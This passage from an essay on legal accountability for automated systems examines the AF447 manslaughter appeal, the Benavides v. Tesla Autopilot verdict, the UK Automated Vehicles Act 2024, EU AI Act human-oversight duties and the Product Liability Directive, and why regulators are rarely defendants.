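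The companies had argued that the pilots' mistakes broke the chain of causation between any earlier fault and the deaths. The appeal court rejected this because it thought the mistakes resulted from the companies' own failure to inform and train the pilots. An error caused by poor training is part of the chain that links the training to the crash, so it cannot break that chain.

The word "certain" is harder to defend. Airbus knew of 20 incidents of icing at high altitude, and those crews had survived. This gives some support to the companies' argument that this crew's actions made the difference. Better training could still have saved a crew that reacted badly, but nobody can test that, so a cautious judge might have called the contribution very probable rather than certain.

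The court also went further than its rule on causation required. It did not rule out errors by the pilots, but its president said that "nothing can be held against them", according to ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The same report quotes the court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible". That may be a fair way to divide blame between the crew and the two defendants, but it would be a poor description of causal responsibility, because the trial did not consider whether the regulators or Thales, which made the sensors, had committed offences.

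Both companies have appealed to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews points of law and does not retry the facts. Airbus objects in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the ruling contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' position at those stages. It does not mention that prosecutors asked for a conviction at the second trial (Bir, 2026). Air France regretted the decision and pointed out that courts had twice rejected its criminal liability, according to Boursorama's *France-Condamnées en appel pour le crash Rio-Paris*. No ruling on the appeals had been reported by autumn 2026, so the convictions are not final.

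The two fines total less than €2,000 for each person killed. They can hardly deter an aircraft manufacturer, and most of the penalty is the public finding of guilt. An association of victims' families welcomed that finding. US courts never made such a finding against Boeing over the 737 MAX.

Four months later, another Paris court reasoned similarly. Boursorama's *Ouagadougou-Alger* reports that the court fined the Spanish airline Swiftair €225,000 over a 2014 crash in Mali that killed 116 people. The crew had not switched on the anti-icing system, and ice in the pressure sensors made the engines slow down automatically. The court decided that negligent training had "contributed with certainty" to the accident. Prosecutors had stressed that the captain had missed a compulsory refresher session on anti-icing. Spanish judges had dismissed a case over the same crash in 2016, so whether a company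 answers for its crew's training may depend on which country's courts hear the case.

### A jury that divided the fault into percentages

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

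Her family and Angulo sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent, even though McGee was not a defendant. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that he had already settled with the plaintiffs.

The total compensation was $59 million for Benavides's parents, a figure given by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed only its share:

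0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) ≈ $42.6 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss. This brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that they were paying attention, and braked automatically for hazards outside its lane. They also thought the name "Autopilot" gave drivers the wrong idea of what the system could do.

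Tesla blamed the driver alone. In July 2026, several business groups supported its appeal in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They point out that Florida law judges a design by the knowledge available when the car was made, and that the three features were not standard in 2019. A car that brakes for objects beside the road might also brake for no reason and cause a crash behind it. They warn that manufacturers will add fewer safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for not adding others.

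The warning about false alarms is reasonable, and Uber had the same worry before the Tempe crash. The warning applies less well to the other two features. Since 2017, General Motors had offered a driver assistance system that had a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped motorways. Such features were rare, but a jury could reasonably decide they were possible. The groups make a stronger point when they stress how reckless McGee was, because he was pressing the accelerator himself, which overrode the car's control of its speed.

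Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). In September, the plaintiffs told the appeals court that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

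Even the punitive damages may depend on the percentages of fault. Tesla (2025) argued in an earlier motion that Florida limits them to three times the compensation awarded against Tesla, which would be about $128 million. Three times the victims' whole compensation would be $387 million, well above the punitive damages the jury awarded. Under Tesla's reading, the driver's share of the fault would therefore reduce Tesla's punishment, although that share does not make Tesla's own conduct any better.

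### How a share of fault differs from guilt and from an accident map

Comparative fault lets a court divide a loss between the parties according to how much each was at fault. This division serves a different purpose from an AcciMap or a criminal verdict, and it does not measure each party's influence, though it can appear to.

| | AcciMap | Comparative fault | Corporate manslaughter in the French cases |
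|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What helped make the accident possible? | How much of the loss should each party bear? | Did this company's negligence contribute to the deaths with certainty? |
| Result | Linked factors, usually without weights | Shares that add up to 100 per cent | Guilty or not guilty, for each company separately |
| Who is included | Anyone with an influence, including governments | Parties whose fault the litigants raise and try to prove | Companies that prosecutors or judges send to trial |
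| Consequence | Recommendations | Compensation | A conviction and a fine |

Because the shares have to add up to 100 per cent, each party's share depends on who else is considered. If the Key Largo jury had also assigned 10 per cent to the designer of the junction, the combined share of McGee and Tesla would have fallen to 90 per cent, although neither had behaved any better. In France, by contrast, convicting Air France did not make Airbus less guilty.

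The law also gives jurors no formula for setting the percentages. They have to weigh how badly each party behaved and how much it contributed to the accident, and another jury could easily have chosen 50 per cent each. The percentages are useful because they let a court hold two parties accountable for the same accident. The prosecutor in the Tempe case did not have this option, because Arizona's criminal courts could not assign Uber a percentage of the guilt.

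A driver who sues is in a worse position than a bystander. According to Marquette University Law School's post, most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and in most American states a driver who was 67 per cent at fault would collect nothing. In the other states, the same driver could claim $3.3 million of a $10 million loss. The manufacturer's incentive to improve its design therefore depends partly on who tends to get hurt.

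Dividing fault by percentage also depends on evidence that the manufacturer may hold. At the trial, the plaintiffs suggested that Tesla had deleted data from the crash. According to Fortune, Tesla admitted it had made a mistake in not providing the evidence earlier but denied that it was deliberate. If a company can lose the record of what its car detected, a jury will find it easier to judge the driver.

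### British law on who answers for a self-driving car

Britain has tried to settle some of these questions before automated vehicles arrive, and in 2018 the government asked its law reform bodies to look into them. *Automated Vehicles* (Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, 2020) proposed a new legal role, the "user-in-charge", for someone who can reach the controls of a car that is driving itself. This person would have to be qualified and fit to drive but would not count as the driver. If the user had to take over, the car would issue a transition demand, an alert the user could see, hear and feel, and allow time to respond. If the user did not respond, the car would stop itself.

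Parliament adopted much of this scheme in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which divides the duties as follows:

| Who | What they answer for |
|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer | Making sure that the car continues to drive itself safely and legally |
| User-in-charge | Responding to transition demands, and matters such as insurance and seat belts, but not the way the car drives itself |
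| Licensed operator, for journeys with no user-in-charge | Detecting and dealing with problems during the journey |
| Secretary of State for Transport | Authorising vehicles, setting safety principles and monitoring how the vehicles perform |
| Statutory inspectors | Finding out why incidents happened, without assigning blame or liability |

The user's immunity covers offences that arise from how the car drives. If the car runs a red light by itself, the police cannot prosecute the user. The immunity ends once the user takes control or the time allowed by a transition demand runs out, so a user who sleeps through the alert could still face prosecution.

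The Act also allows a car to be called self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Autopilot as McGee used it would fail this test, so a British driver in his position would get no immunity. A company therefore cannot sell a car as self-driving while relying on the person inside to catch the car's mistakes, which removes the conditions for the clearest kind of moral crumple zone. The risk of a crumple zone is greater in cars that fall just short of the test, whose drivers have very little to do yet keep full legal responsibility.

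A self-driving company commits a crime if it withholds or falsifies safety information, and the penalties are heavier if somebody dies or is seriously injured. Individuals in the company can be guilty too. After the 737 MAX crashes, prosecutors had to prove that a particular employee intended to defraud the regulator. A specific duty to provide safety information should be easier to enforce, though a court would still need to know who had the information.

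Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates victims first and may then recover the money from whoever was liable. Victims therefore do not have to wait while liability is divided, and the argument over each party's share is left to companies that can afford lawyers. But the injured person may never learn who was at fault, because the companies can settle in private.

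Most of the 2024 Act takes effect only when ministers make detailed regulations. In June 2025, the government planned to open permits for small commercial services, such as driverless taxis, in spring 2026, and aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. No court has yet had to decide where the user's immunity ends, which will probably be the most contested part of the Act.

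### European rules on human oversight and defective products

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires a human overseer for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

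Article 26 covers the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The two articles do not apply directly to cars, aircraft or ships, which have their own approval rules. The defence analyst would not benefit either, because the Act excludes military systems.

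The new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for damage caused by defective products that enter the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that a later update introduces. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

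These presumptions would have helped anyone who had to prove what Tesla's software detected. Unlike in Florida, a manufacturer's liability to a victim under the directive does not shrink because a third party, such as the driver, also contributed to the harm. If the Key Largo crash had happened under these rules and the court had found the car defective, Benavides's family and Angulo could have claimed all their compensation from the manufacturer. On the jury's figures that would be $129 million instead of $42.6 million, although European courts award much smaller sums. The manufacturer could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. If McGee himself had claimed compensation, the court could have reduced or refused it because he was partly at fault.

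### Whether a legal duty to oversee gives real control

Article 14 lists the right abilities, but a person can have the power to override a system without having much effect on its decisions. The analyst who follows 99 per cent of recommendations can reject any of them, yet has a share of only 0.08 in Douer and Meyer's measure. Article 26 is more promising because it makes the employer responsible for the overseer's training and authority. It does not mention time, and an overseer with ten seconds per item could have training, a manual and the authority to override the system but still be unable to check its recommendations. A court might, however, treat enough time as part of the "support" that an overseer needs.

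*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

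This is close to what Article 14 is meant to prevent, but it is not a test of the law, because the participants had not received the training that Article 26 requires. A single applicant's file also may not reveal that a system is biased. Someone who compared hundreds of decisions would have a better chance of noticing. That suggests giving part of the oversight to a person or team that looks at patterns across decisions and can stop the system without justifying the stop case by case.

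Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found little evidence that people can do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems. He proposed requiring agencies to show, before adopting a system, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works.

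An agency could run such a test by secretly adding known errors to the overseers' normal work. If it inserted 50 wrong recommendations among several thousand and the overseers caught 10, the detection rate would be 20 per cent. The agency would then find it hard to call the overseers a safeguard, or to blame one of them for the next error that gets through, although the result would not mean that they are lazy. The AI Act does not explicitly require deployers to measure this rate.

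The British and European rules therefore carry opposite risks. The immunity in the British Act could leave a harmed person with nobody to question except a company and its insurer. Under the European rules, that person can question the human overseer, but the overseer may have been unable to prevent the harm. The IMO's code for autonomous ships is closer to the European approach because a master ashore keeps overall responsibility for the ship.

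### Why regulators are rarely defendants

No regulator stood trial over flight 447. In the appeal court's view, Airbus had prevented the European Union Aviation Safety Agency from acting, because the severity rating was too low to trigger an order. This may be right, but the agency's decision to rely on that rating also deserved an explanation, and a trial of two companies was not suited to providing one.

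The law often rules out prosecuting a public body. The French Penal Code makes companies and other organisations criminally liable but excludes the state. In the UK, the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 generally does not apply to how a public authority carries out statutory inspections. Prosecutors can still charge an individual official, but they would have to connect that person's conduct to a death, which is harder because regulators usually act through the companies they supervise.

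People who sue for damages face a similar barrier in the United States. In 1973, a fire in the lavatory of a Boeing 707 killed most of the people aboard as it approached Paris. The airline and some of the families argued that the US aviation authority had certified the aircraft without checking whether the waste bin met its fire rules. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected the claims. The agency had chosen to rely on manufacturers and spot-check their work, and the law does not allow people to sue over such policy choices. The ruling has the awkward result that the more checking a regulator delegates, the less likely it is to face a claim for missing something.

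There are good reasons to give regulators some protection from lawsuits. A legislature decides how many inspectors a country can afford, and a jury that sees one crash is in a poor position to revise that decision. Taxpayers would pay any damages, possibly out of the inspection budget. A regulator that feared lawsuits might also refuse to approve new equipment that was safer than the old.

English courts have allowed an exception for more specific failures. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), a passenger was injured in a home-built aircraft that an inspector had certified as fit to fly. The Court of Appeal decided that the inspector and the association behind the certificate owed the passenger a duty of care. The case concerned the inspection of one aircraft, which is easier to judge than a policy on how much to inspect.

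Regulators more often answer to legislatures and inquiries. Legislatures are not always neutral. When Congress questioned the FAA about delegating work to Boeing, some members were asking about the effects of their own policy. A British public inquiry is more independent and can compel witnesses and documents, but by law it cannot decide anyone's civil or criminal liability, and a minister normally decides whether to hold one. Courts can also review whether a regulator acted lawfully. They usually send a flawed decision back to the regulator to make again, which helps future passengers more than those already harmed.

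The Automated Vehicles Act may test these arrangements because the Secretary of State for Transport will authorise self-driving cars, monitor their safety and appoint the inspectors who investigate incidents. If an inspector found that the department should not have authorised a car, the finding would reflect on the minister who appoints inspectors. Air accident investigators already work inside the same department and have a good reputation for independence, so inspectors can be independent despite this conflict. Members of Parliament would still need to see the authorisation file as well as the inspector's report, because the file would show what the department knew when it authorised the car.
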